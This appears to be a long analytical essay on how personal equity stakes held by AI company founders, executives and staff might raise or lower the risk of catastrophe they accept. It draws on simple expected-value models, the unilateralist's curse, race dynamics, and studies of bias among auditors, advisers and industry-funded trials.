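Anthropic's founders probably hold nearly all their wealth in Anthropic shares, though outsiders know little about their other assets. Sloan noted that they became billionaires less than two years before the listing and have sold little since. Among leaders of other AI developers, the share of personal wealth that depends on AI varies widely.

Musk's SpaceX owns xAI, launches rockets and sells satellite internet. His fortune, which Daily Tribune put at $657 billion in May, also includes a large stake in the carmaker Tesla. SpaceX paid him $54,080 in 2025 but has promised him more shares if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI makes move to go public one week after rival Anthropic* reported that SpaceX was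 aiming for a valuation of about $1.75 trillion when it listed, which would have to more than quadruple to meet the first condition. Fast progress in AI would help with that but do much less for the Mars condition, and Musk must meet both to get the shares.

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta, and the stake makes up most of his wealth. The Anthropic founders also have most of their wealth in one company, but Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising. If Meta withdrew its best AI model, its advertising business would still be worth a great deal, although investors who had bought shares because of its AI plans would presumably sell.

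Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and sold it to Google in 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. He still runs it, now as an executive of Alphabet, Google's parent, which has not published his holdings. The pay of his boss, Sundar Pichai, gives an idea of how equity works for a salaried executive there. Pichai's official pay in 2025 was $10.9 million, most of it for security. By a measure that also counts changes in the value of his unvested shares, he made $213.9 million, so Alphabet's share price matters a lot to someone in his position.

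Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, made his first fortune from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that also paid for DeepSeek's early work. According to Chinese company records, he owned about 84% of DeepSeek in early 2025, the largest percentage stake of any leading founder. His stake was also among the hardest to value, because estimates of DeepSeek's worth at the time ranged from $1 billion to more than $150 billion.

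| Person | Known stake in the developer or its parent | Other wealth or pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each Anthropic founder | About 1.3%, worth $19.7 billion or slightly more at the offer price | Probably small by comparison, apart from cash from share sales |
| Krishna Rao, Anthropic | 9.5 million shares, nearly all as options | Salary of $1.25 million, plus unvested equity |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | About 3.5%, nearly $30 billion in May 2026 | Cerebras, Helion, part of Altman's family office |
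| Sam Altman, OpenAI | None directly | Reddit, Stripe, Helion |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX (xAI) | A large stake in the combined company | Tesla |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | About 13% | Small by comparison |
| Demis Hassabis, Alphabet | Not public | Proceeds of the 2014 sale |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | About 84% in early 2025 | High-Flyer |

A founder who owns other businesses depends less on the next model's success, so he should find it easier to delay its release. But he also has less to lose if a model causes a serious accident. A scandal that halved Anthropic's value would cost Amodei nearly half his wealth, while a scandal at xAI would still leave Musk with his stakes in SpaceX and Tesla. A founder with a second fortune can also keep funding an AI project long after investors in a stand-alone company would have lost patience. It's therefore hard to say in general whether founders are more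 careful when their wealth is in one company or spread across several.

### A chief executive without shares

Altman told the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI, but his outside investments may still give him a financial reason to hurry. He owns stakes in the payments company Stripe, the discussion site Reddit and Helion. Reddit has licensed its content to OpenAI since 2024. The Indian Express reported that he left Helion's board in March 2026 because Helion and OpenAI were looking to work together. He no longer takes part in Helion's decisions, but his shares still gain value if OpenAI becomes a customer.

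Suppose a chief executive owns no part of her AI company but has $500 million invested in a power start-up. The AI company agrees to buy the start-up's electricity, the start-up's value doubles, and she gains $500 million. The more computing power the AI company needs, the larger such a contract can be, so she has a financial interest in its rapid growth even though she holds no shares in it. Barring her from voting on the contract would address the conflict over its price, but she would still have an interest in how fast the AI company expands.

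A chief executive may also expect a grant of shares later. One per cent of OpenAI would be worth $12.5 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation investors used in November 2026. If Altman thought he had a one in five chance of receiving that much, its expected value to him would be $2.5 billion, and would rise and fall with OpenAI's valuation as real shares do. The grant would also depend on his keeping the job and the board's goodwill.

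No evidence has emerged that Altman expects an equity grant. He has gone without equity for more than a decade, and the board did not give him any in the 2025 restructuring, when it had an obvious occasion to do so. However, Musk's lawsuit was pending throughout the restructuring, and a grant worth billions would have helped Musk's case in front of a jury. The lawsuit is now a much smaller obstacle, and Altman has said publicly that he should have taken the stock.

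He describes money as a minor motive. He told Vanity Fair that it used to motivate him a lot but that there is no more "stuff" he wants, according to Dina. Asked whether he does the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true" and that he wanted to leave a mark and have the most interesting and impactful job in the world. Someone with these motives would lose something if a competitor released a better model first, because running the second-best AI company is a less impactful job. He can't reduce that potential loss by selling shares, and it isn't disclosed in any filing.

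Altman also called his lack of equity a "big trust-destroying thing". He may be right, although the argument is convenient for someone who wishes he had taken the stock. People can allow for a large shareholder's financial interest when he tells them that a model is safe, but they have to guess why a chief executive would work for almost nothing, and some will suspect motives worse than greed.

Amodei has about $20 billion in Anthropic and Altman has almost nothing in OpenAI, yet OpenAI is not developing AI noticeably more slowly. This doesn't rule out personal shareholdings as the main force behind a developer's pace, because OpenAI's president has about $30 billion at stake, thousands of its employees hold equity, and Altman answers to investors who want a return. The comparison does suggest that a chief executive's lack of shares makes little difference when his colleagues hold equity.

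Altman's remark about having all the stuff he wants also applies to Anthropic's founders. A person with $20 billion who loses $2 billion can still buy anything she could before, but she has less to give away or spend on political causes and new companies, and she ranks slightly lower among the rich. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so much of the loss would fall on the causes they support. How strongly a 10% price move tempts a founder therefore depends on how much she cares about giving, politics, new companies and her rank. An employee with a mortgage and $1 million in unvested stock may care more about a much smaller sum.

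## How a personal stake changes the risk a person will accept

A shareholder gains if a release succeeds but has something to lose if it goes wrong. Her threshold for proceeding is the highest probability of disaster she would accept. Comparing it with the threshold that would be best for everyone shows how far her stake could distort her choice, even if she estimates the danger perfectly.

### The threshold for proceeding

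If going ahead has probability p of disaster, a person who would gain g from success and lose l from disaster has an average gain of (1 − p) × g and an average loss of p × l. The gain is larger whenever p is below the threshold g / (g + l). Someone who would gain 1 or lose 9 therefore goes ahead at any risk below 10%.

Joan, the invented engineer, holds roughly $9 million of equity in a company that is about to release a model. If the release goes well, her shares gain $1 million. If it causes a disaster that ruins the company, they become worthless. Counting only her own money, she gains on average as long as the risk of disaster is below a threshold of 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. For everyone else, a successful release would bring benefits worth $50 billion and a disaster would cost $10 trillion, so their threshold is 50 / (50 + 10,000), or about 0.5%. At a 3% risk, the release would on average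 make Joan money and cost everyone else about $250 billion.

If Joan cared only about money, giving her more shares would not change her threshold. With twice as many, she would gain $2 million or lose $18 million, so her threshold would still be 2 / 20, or 10%. A bigger stake matters because it outweighs the other things she cares about. Suppose she would give up $1 to spare the rest of the world $1 million of losses. To her, other people's benefits then count as $50,000 and their losses as $10 million. With no shares, her threshold would be the public's 0.5%. With $9 million of shares it rises to 5.2%, and with $90 million to 9.1%, approaching the shareholders' 10%.

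A personal stake can also make its holder too cautious. If releasing a free medical model would add only $10,000 to the value of her shares, and a disaster would wipe them out, she can expect to gain financially only if the chance of disaster is below about 0.1%. The public should accept far more risk if the model would save enough lives.

### Why the richest may not be the most tempted

These sums count every dollar equally, although an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, in which a person's satisfaction rises with the natural logarithm of her wealth. Every doubling of her wealth then adds the same amount of satisfaction, about 0.7 units.

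An employee who goes from $1 million to $45 million gains about 3.8 units. A founder who goes from $20 billion to $40 billion gains about 0.7, although he receives more than 450 times as much money. If they face the same danger, the employee has much more reason to take the risk.

She is most tempted before the $44 million is secure. Once she owns it and can sell it, doubling her wealth again adds only 0.7 units, the same as for the founder. Decisions that determine whether a company goes public may therefore tempt its staff more than later decisions do. The founder's 0.7 also measures only the benefit of money to its owner. If he wants to give the second $20 billion away, its value to him may shrink much more slowly.

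### How much extinction risk wealth can buy

To turn units of satisfaction into a threshold for acceptable risk, we have to put a value on staying alive. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, did this for a whole society in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), where he asked how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. He took a year of life to be worth about $250,000 to an average American, or roughly six times the $40,000 or so she consumes in a year.

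In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. The ratio of growth to risk is ten, so society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. With logarithmic utility, that takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total chance of extinction has reached one in three. If the annual risk is 2%, the ratio is five. A year of life is already worth six times annual consumption today, so society should stop at once.

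The answer also depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists call the curvature of utility. Logarithmic utility has a curvature of 1. At a curvature of 2, an average American's satisfaction is 6 on Jones's scale and can't exceed 7 however rich she becomes. In that case, society uses the AI for only four and a half years and accepts a 4% chance of extinction.

Jones's second model has a single risk at the moment of adoption. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that society should accept in three cases.

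| Curvature | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives raise the risk a person will accept so much because their benefit isn't capped the way the benefit of more money is. Impatience can also raise it. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), early gains from growth can outweigh extinction for a planner who discounts the future, even when extinction is eventually certain.

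Jones modelled a planner who counts everybody's gains and losses equally, so his thresholds don't apply to a shareholder. But his utility formulas also apply to a single person who would die in the disaster. If people spend 4% of their wealth each year, $1 million pays for the consumption of Jones's average American.

| Person and gain from success | Threshold, logarithmic utility | Threshold, curvature of 2 |
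| --- | --- | --- |
| Average American whose consumption doubles | 10% | 8% |
| Employee who goes from $1 million to $45 million | 39% | 14% |
| Founder who goes from $20 billion to $40 billion | 4% | 0.0004% |

The average American and the employee start with the same standard of living and fear death equally. With logarithmic utility, the employee still accepts almost four times as much risk as the average American, because she would gain much more. The founder accepts the least risk, which is consistent with Jones' remark that rich people should be less willing to gamble with their lives.

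Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that humanity is destroyed is well above the founder's threshold in either column. If the formulas are roughly right, the pleasure of spending a second $20 billion can't explain why he keeps building AI, so he must also care about something else, such as his company's mission, his influence or the good he could do with the money, or he must think that his company adds much less than 10% to the danger.

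### Shareholders would die too

The employee in the table has a higher threshold than the average American, who owns no shares in the company, even though both would die in the same disaster. Some people doubt that equity could lead anyone to risk extinction, since shareholders couldn't spend their gains if they died. This is a good reason to expect some caution, but the difference in thresholds suggests that equity can still increase the risk a person will accept.

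Fear of death can even make a person accept more risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people alive today will die anyway unless medicine improves enormously. He assumed that they have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligent AI could raise this to 1,400 years by stopping ageing. If p is the risk of annihilation, launching the AI increases their life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any p below 97%. If AI would add only 20 years, the threshold is 33%.

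Most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch rather than whether to. Waiting gives safety research time to reduce the danger, but people die in the meantime. In many of his scenarios, the best choice is to pause for months or a few years once the system exists. He deliberately left out future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction and have no stake in how long anyone alive today lives. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom found the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances, although he is 58 and has more reason than most to want an early cure for ageing.

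Self-interest also affects how long a person would wait before launching an AGI system. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* compares the danger of launching with the background danger of living without the system. Suppose safety work reduces the launch risk by about 10% of its current level each year. If humanity's background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, waiting is worthwhile until the launch risk falls to about 1%. But a person who cares only about her own survival may face a 1% chance of dying each year from ordinary causes, so she would launch once the risk fell to about 9%.

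A selfish person might accept a high risk of extinction without owning any shares. Money could even make her more cautious. Bostrom noted that people with comfortable lives should prefer a later launch than people who are poor, old or ill. An insider's willingness to take a large gamble is therefore weak evidence that equity is the reason.

### Limited losses and the shape of the payoff

A disaster that doesn't kill shareholders could still destroy the value of their shares. Say that releasing a model now rather than later would raise the share price by 5%, and that a disaster would make the shares worthless. A shareholder who cares only about money should then oppose the release if the chance of disaster is above 5 / (5 + 100), or 4.8%. Her stake restrains her most when the gain from releasing early is small.

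The restraint weakens when a disaster could cost more than the company is worth. Consider a company worth $100 billion that could add $30 billion to its value by releasing a system that might do $500 billion of damage. If its owners had to pay for all the damage, their threshold would be 30 / 530, or 5.7%. Limited liability caps their loss at $100 billion, which raises the threshold to 30 / 130, or 23%.

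A shareholder may also sell before the damage appears. If she gains 5% on all her shares and then sells half of them, a later disaster costs her about half as much, and her threshold rises from 4.8% to roughly 9%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Their staff also have less incentive, since they may have sold most of their stock by the time investigators find the cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says that executives' incentives probably favour short-term revenue growth over long-term safety.

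Stock options can make losses even smaller, depending on the exercise price. The table compares the average value of each holding after a risky decision that is equally likely to raise an $83 share price by half or cut it in half.

| Holding | Price stays at $83 | Price rises or falls by half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One share | $83 | $83 |
| Option with an exercise price of $83 | $0 | $20.75 |
| Option with an exercise price of $0.52 | $82.48 | $82.48 |

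The holder of the $83 option gains $41.50 if the price rises and loses nothing if it falls, so volatility alone makes her better off. The holder of the $0.52 option gains and loses almost exactly like a shareholder. At the $2.91 average exercise price of Anthropic employees' options, the share price would have to fall by more than 96% from the offer price before an option stopped gaining and losing value like a share. Most of these employees therefore gain little extra from volatility. The effect is larger at a young company, where the exercise price is close to the current value, or after a crash.

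Suppose an employee's options have an exercise price of $83 and the share price drops to $40. She would gain nothing on the options from a steady recovery to $80 and lose nothing on them in a bankruptcy, so in the formula l is zero and the threshold is 100%. Her only reasons to avoid a desperate gamble are her job, her reputation, her other savings and her conscience.

Ordinary shares can have the opposite effect on someone with most of her wealth in one company. If her utility is logarithmic, losing half her wealth hurts her more than gaining half would please her. She would turn down the even bet in the table, while an investor with stock in 500 companies would hardly care. Employees could therefore be more cautious than outside investors about gambles that might ruin the company.

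### When any one developer can act

One person's risk threshold may not matter much if others at the company can stop a reckless decision. But several companies can build advanced AI, and each can release a system without the others' permission, which creates a problem even if nobody is selfish.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the unilateralist's curse, a problem for any group whose members can each act alone. Each member estimates how good an action would be for the world, and some estimates are too high. Because one person is enough to take the action, the most optimistic member decides whether it happens. Its example is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done before him. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

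Suppose five developers are each deciding whether to release a dangerous system. Its true value to the world is −1, so nobody should release it. Each developer's estimate of that value contains an independent random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer releases the system if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error above +1. Each developer therefore has a 15.9% chance of releasing the system and an 84.1% chance of holding back. The chance that all five hold back is 0.841⁵, or 42%, so the chance that at least one releases it is 58%.

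If one developer receives a private bonus of 0.5 for going ahead, that developer proceeds after any error above +0.5, which has a probability of 30.9%, and the chance of a release rises to 65%. If all five have the bonus, the chance rises to 84%. These figures would be the same if the developers received no bonus but overestimated the value by 0.5 on average, so an outsider who saw only what they released could not tell whether the bonus or overestimation was the cause.

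As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues proposed that each member give more weight to the group. For example, the members could hold a majority vote and all respect the result. The table shows how well this works for the five developers.

| Private bonus | Chance of release if any one can act | Chance of release by majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58% | 3% |
| 0.5 for one developer | 65% | 5% |
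| 0.5 for all five | 84% | 17% |
| 1.5 for all five | 99.7% | 83% |

Voting corrects independent errors well, because three developers rarely make the same large mistake at once, but it works much less well when they all want the same outcome. With a bonus of 1.5, releasing looks worthwhile to the typical developer, although it still harms the world. One developer deciding alone would proceed 69% of the time, so a vote makes the harmful release more likely, and adding voters with the same bonus would make it almost certain. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote reduces systematic bias only if people's biases are at least partly independent. Five companies whose staff all own stock in AI do not meet that condition very well.

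A vote among today's developers can add to the problem because it favours people who were optimistic enough to start an AI company and leaves out those who could have started one but decided it was too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues discussed including everyone the decision would affect, which would also bring in people without shares.

A developer could also correct for the curse on its own by requiring a higher estimate before it acts. In one version of the model, each of two well-meaning developers should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above about 1. A private bonus of 0.5 would cancel nearly all the extra caution that two developers need.

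The assumption of independent errors probably overstates the curse for AI. Developers read the same research and hire from the same small group of people, so they may make the same errors. If their errors were identical, five developers would behave like one, and the chance of a harmful release would be 16% without the bonus and 31% with it. The private stake would still almost double that chance.

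The curse can also apply in reverse, when any one person can block a useful action. Suppose a system would benefit the world by 1, and each of five reviewers inside a company can veto it. With the same random errors, at least one of them blocks it 58% of the time. If each has a bonus of 0.5 for approving it, this falls to 29%. A company with many vetoes might therefore approve more good products when its reviewers own stock, though it would also approve more bad ones.

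### "Others will do it anyway"

A developer that knows a system is dangerous may still argue that holding back would achieve nothing, because a competitor will build it anyway. If that's true, only the risk the developer adds should count.

Suppose a developer would gain 1 from success and lose 9 in a disaster, whoever causes it. If no one else is building AI, the developer benefits on average from building it only if the risk of disaster is below 10%. If competitors will create a 20% risk anyway, the developer would lose 1.8 on average by staying out. It does better by joining as long as it adds less than eight percentage points, keeping the total risk below 28%. In general, if the developer would gain g from success and lose l in a disaster, and competitors create a risk r, the limit on the total risk is (g + r × l) / (g + l).

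This reasoning can make everyone worse off. Suppose five such developers would each add five percentage points to the risk by releasing a system. If none of them releases one, each gets 0. If all do, the total risk is 25%, and each gets 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 9, or −1.5. But once four have released systems, the fifth gets −1.8 by staying out and −1.5 by joining. Holding back alone would not help any of them, even though all five would prefer an agreement to stop.

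Tan (2025) went further in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* and concluded that making a catastrophe worse doesn't slow a race between two developers. Both lose the same amount whichever one causes the catastrophe, so the loss cancels out when a developer compares going first with going second. A worse catastrophe instead enlarges what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of situations in which both go ahead even though the expected result is negative.

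The result depends on the strong assumptions that the second developer gets almost nothing and that waiting gives it no protection from the disaster. The first doesn't fit the industry in late 2026, when investors valued both Anthropic and OpenAI at more than $1 trillion. Abraham, Kavner and Moon had earlier found that developers could keep to an agreement if the harm from a disaster would outweigh the advantage of being first. Tan responds that they modelled the choice before a race begins, while his model covers a race in progress.

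Equity helps make the race between companies personal for their staff. A researcher with no shares loses little money if a competitor releases the better model, and she may be glad if the competitor is careful. A colleague with $10 million in her employer's stock has a financial reason to want the company to win. If she also owned stock in the competitor, she would lose less if the competitor released first. This fits Tan's finding that sharing the prize makes developers less inclined to rush.

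Some developers claim that their participation makes the world safer, because they would otherwise leave the field to less careful companies. If they are right, even someone with no shares should want them to continue. But the claim depends on guesses about what competitors would do and how much safer one's own company is. A shareholder who exaggerates the danger from competitors or the safety of their own company can continue with a clear conscience. The argument also leaves out the possibility that one company's progress leads others to raise more money and work faster to catch up.

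### The price of a delay

Most decisions about risk inside an AI company are about how much time to take, such as whether to spend another three months testing a model. If a delay cut the share price by 5%, each Anthropic founder would lose about $1 billion, and an employee with $44 million of stock would lose $2.2 million.

At a required return of 10% a year, receiving the same profits three months later would reduce the company's value by only about 2.4%. A 5% fall implies that investors also expect the company to lose customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists losing market share to less cautious developers as a risk of delaying a release for more testing. Part of that loss is not a loss to society, because competitors' shareholders gain when the customers move. The delay therefore looks more expensive to the company's staff than it is for the world.

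A 5% change is not unusual for a new stock. Anthropic aimed for an offer price of $70 to $78 but charged $83, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), which is 6% above the top of that range. But market swings are as likely to help an employee as hurt her, and nobody at the company chooses them. A delay, however, has a predictable cost, and her colleagues will know who asked for it.

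With logarithmic utility, a 5% fall in the stock lowers the founder's and the employee's satisfaction by the same 0.05 units if all their wealth is in it. On Jones's scale, staying alive is worth about 16 units to the founder and 10 to the employee. If they cared only about themselves, the founder would accept the delay in return for a reduction of at least 0.3 percentage points in his chance of dying in an AI disaster, and the employee would want at least 0.5 points. At a curvature of 2, a much smaller reduction would be enough for both.

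A purely selfish founder would accept a 0.3% chance of killing all eight billion people, or 24 million deaths on average, to avoid a 5% loss. But if he valued the rest of humanity at just 99 times his own life, he would accept the delay even if it reduced the risk by only 0.003 percentage points, a hundredth as much. He would have to be extraordinarily selfish to refuse a delay that would clearly make extinction less likely, but he could refuse much more easily if he believed the extra testing would achieve nothing.

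## What studies in other fields show about money, belief and risk-taking

A shareholder who cares about other people can oppose a safety delay with a clear conscience only if she believes the extra testing is unnecessary. Psychologists and economists have studied for decades whether a personal interest can produce such a belief. Others have studied whether executives take bigger risks when their pay rises more with success than it falls with failure. None of the studies below took place at an AI company, but several involved people in similar positions, such as auditors who judge the company that pays them.

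### Telling sincere bias from misreporting

An auditor who approves a client's doubtful accounts may have talked himself into thinking they are fine, or he may know they are wrong and sign anyway to keep the client. An outsider who sees only the signature can't tell which. The difference matters because the threat of prison should deter an auditor who knows the accounts are wrong, but does little to deter one who sincerely thinks they are right.

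After a series of American financial scandals, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006) that sincere bias was a large part of the problem. They proposed a "moral seduction theory" to explain why professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them.

Researchers can test whether a bias is sincere by asking people for a private estimate and paying them if it is accurate. People who know the truth then have a reason to report it, so an error that still favours their own side is probably sincere. Researchers can also look at what people do with their own money. Neither method shows where the bias came from, because people who were already optimistic may have chosen the job. Experimenters can rule that out only by assigning people to sides at random.

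### Taking sides in a lawsuit

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed a series of experiments that did all of this except follow people's own money. In the experiments, a motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. Two participants play the plaintiff and the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knows the other has read them too. They then guess how much a judge who saw the same material awarded the motorcyclist. (The answer was $30,560.)

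*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a version of the experiment in which each participant earned a $1 bonus for guessing within $5,000 of the judge's award. The judge had already ruled, so a plaintiff gained nothing by guessing too high and could lose the bonus. Yet in the early experiments, plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as large as defendants'.

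After guessing, the pair had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. Every five minutes without one cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, and the judge's award applied if they never agreed. Pairs whose guesses were far apart settled less often. This did not prove that biased guesses caused the failures, since a stubborn person might both guess high and refuse to compromise.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) told some pairs which side they were on before they read the testimony, and told the others only after they had read it and made their guesses. Stubborn people were equally likely to be in either group. The pairs who knew their side while reading made guesses that were much further apart, and more of them failed to settle. They had apparently interpreted the testimony in their own favour as they read, which is harder to do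 after forming an opinion.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff later tested a remedy in *Creating Convergence* (1997). They asked 49 pairs of business students at two American universities to play the same case. They told about half of the pairs that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and asked each of those students to list theirs.

| Experiment and group | Average gap between the two sides' guesses | Pairs that failed to settle |
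| --- | --- | --- |
| 1995, learned their side before reading | About $18,600 | 28% |
| 1995, learned their side after reading | About $6,900 | 6% |
| 1997, no list | $21,783 | 35% |
| 1997, listed their own weaknesses | $4,676 | 4% |

In the instructions for the 1997 experiment, the researchers also warned plaintiffs that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, and defendants that judges often award more. Some students may have adjusted their guesses to fit the hint. But in earlier work, Babcock and Loewenstein had found that merely telling people about the bias changed neither their guesses nor how often they settled. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

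The participants in the 1997 experiment were students with little at stake beyond a small part of a course grade. But when Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory for *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, their results were largely in line with the original.

Bargaining research from the 1990s suggested that people who earn the right to divide a sum of money offer their partner less than people who receive that right by chance. *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game* reports three experiments with more than 1,250 participants that failed to reproduce this result. The result concerns what people feel entitled to keep, so the failure isn't direct evidence against the lawsuit findings, but it is a reason to put more weight on findings that have been replicated.

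Evidence from real disputes is harder to interpret. Babcock and Loewenstein also studied wage negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side compared local salaries with those in other districts and tended to choose districts that helped its argument. A union official might sincerely think the better-paying districts are the relevant ones, or might pick them as a tactic. Autor noted this problem and added that some other factor may have explained both the choice of districts and the strikes.

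Professionals and advanced students also show the effect. In *More Than a Feelin'*, Eigen and Listokin randomly assigned law students in mock appeals to one side of a case. The students came to think that both the evidence and morality strongly supported their side. Because the assignment was random, they can't have chosen the side they already agreed with.

The same article reports a finding closer to the work of an AI safety tester, because the experts were estimating how dangerous someone was. Psychologists used professional scoring methods to assess criminal defendants from the same facts. Those who believed the prosecution had hired them gave higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence.

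### Valuing a company for a client

None of those experiments separated the effect of money from the effect of belonging to a side. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tried to do this in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* by putting 112 people into groups of four. Each group had a buyer and a seller of a company called E-Settle, plus one adviser for the buyer and one for the seller. All four read the same information. The advisers first gave their clients a public report on the company's value.

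The experimenter then asked each adviser for a private estimate of E-Settle's value, as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and any adviser who came within $3 million of that figure received an extra $3. The sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million.

The researchers also varied the advisers' pay. Some received a fixed $9, others earned more if the sale price favoured their client, and the rest could receive up to $10 in future business if the client was satisfied. These differences had no significant effect on the private estimates. Advisers with a fixed fee also made estimates that favoured their client, although they gained nothing by it.

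This null result is the best evidence here against the idea that money in particular distorts belief, but it isn't strong. The 56 advisers were split across two sides and three pay schemes, with only about nine in each combination, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The payments were also tiny. Advisers whose pay depended on the price earned an extra 50 cents for each $1 million it moved in their client's favour.

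Moore and colleagues suggested another reason why pay made so little difference. People who take a side for money can tell themselves that they did it for the money, while those with no obvious reward find their behaviour harder to explain and may resolve the discomfort by deciding that their side is right. If so, visible payments could distort belief less than loyalty does.

In a third experiment, with another 112 people, every adviser received a fixed $9, and the researchers varied how well advisers knew their clients. Some never met their clients, some only exchanged paperwork with them, and some spent a few minutes chatting with them about home towns and hobbies. Sellers' advisers still gave higher private estimates than buyers' advisers, at $16.5 million compared with $11.3 million. Advisers who never met their clients seemed less biased than the rest, but the difference was small enough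 to be due to chance.

The advisers recognised that their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. In the experiment that varied pay, buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by $130,000 on average, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the experiment on personal ties, 57% of advisers bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors', but only 25% were.

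The advisers may have leaned towards their clients in private only to stay consistent with what they had already said in public. Moore and colleagues acknowledged this, and replied that people often bring their beliefs into line with their behaviour. Under either explanation, paying for accuracy did not undo the influence of the earlier public statement. A safety manager who has already defended a release to colleagues may be similarly influenced by that defence when judging new test results.

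The same researchers ran a simpler test on 139 working auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five difficult accounting problems. Half imagined that the company in each problem had hired them, and the others imagined working for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for the others. When the auditors chose a valuation themselves, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

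The exercise was hypothetical and didn't reward accuracy, so the results can't show whether the auditors were sincerely biased or were answering as they thought their job required. The effect is still notable because these auditors had reasons to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the study's consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

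People may also be biased when they judge rules meant to limit bias. Carnegie Mellon University reported that financial planners showed this bias when evaluating conflict-of-interest policies for their own field. The research began after doctors objected to a hospital's new policy, and the researchers wondered whether the objections would seem ridiculous if they concerned a different profession. AI employees who help write their own company's rules on share ownership could be biased in the same way.

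### Who pays for a clinical trial

A drug company that pays for a trial of its own drug is in much the same position as an AI company that tests its own model. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The first ratio means that if 50 of 100 studies with other funding found that a product worked, we would expect about 64 of 100 industry-funded studies to find the same.

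The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate in quality on whether products worked and low on overall conclusions. They had only four papers on harmful side effects, the subject closest to AI safety testing. These gave a ratio of 1.37, but the true figure could plausibly be from 0.64 to 2.93. So we can't tell from the review whether sponsors' studies play down harm.

Poor methods don't seem to explain the difference between industry-funded studies and others. Industry-funded studies did about as well on most standard checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping participants or researchers from knowing who is getting which treatment. Cochrane concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks cannot explain.

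A company can produce a favourable study without anyone lying or fooling themselves, for instance by comparing its drug with a weak alternative. It may also fund mainly trials of drugs that already look promising, in which case some of the favourable results are deserved. The review cannot separate these explanations from sincere bias. It did find that conclusions matched results less often in industry-funded studies than in other studies. That points to a problem in how researchers interpret or present their results, but they could be either misreading the data or knowingly overselling it.

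These studies also measured who funded the research rather than what individual researchers owned. A scientist at a university may receive a company's grant without owning its shares. The review is therefore better evidence about a developer's influence over its own tests than about the effect of a tester's personal equity.

### Stock options and large bets

Options can reward volatility, so they could encourage an executive to gamble. Sanders and Hambrick (2007), in *Swinging for the fences*, tested this on 950 randomly selected American companies in the Standard & Poor's indices. They calculated what proportion of each chief executive's pay came from options over three years, then looked at the company's investments and performance, according to NCEO's *Large Option Grants to CEOs Appear to Hurt Investors*.

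Companies whose chief executives received many options invested more and had more extreme results, with more big losses than big gains. According to Newser's summary of a Reuters report, more than 10% of these executives had extreme losses and 6.8% had big gains. Among executives with few options, 2.5% had extreme losses.

The researchers did not assign the options at random. A board that wants a bold strategy may hire a bold chief executive and pay him in options, and the losses would then reflect the strategy rather than his pay. The study also can't show what the executives believed. An executive who knowingly takes a bad bet because he won't bear the loss produces the same results as one who has convinced himself that the bet is good.

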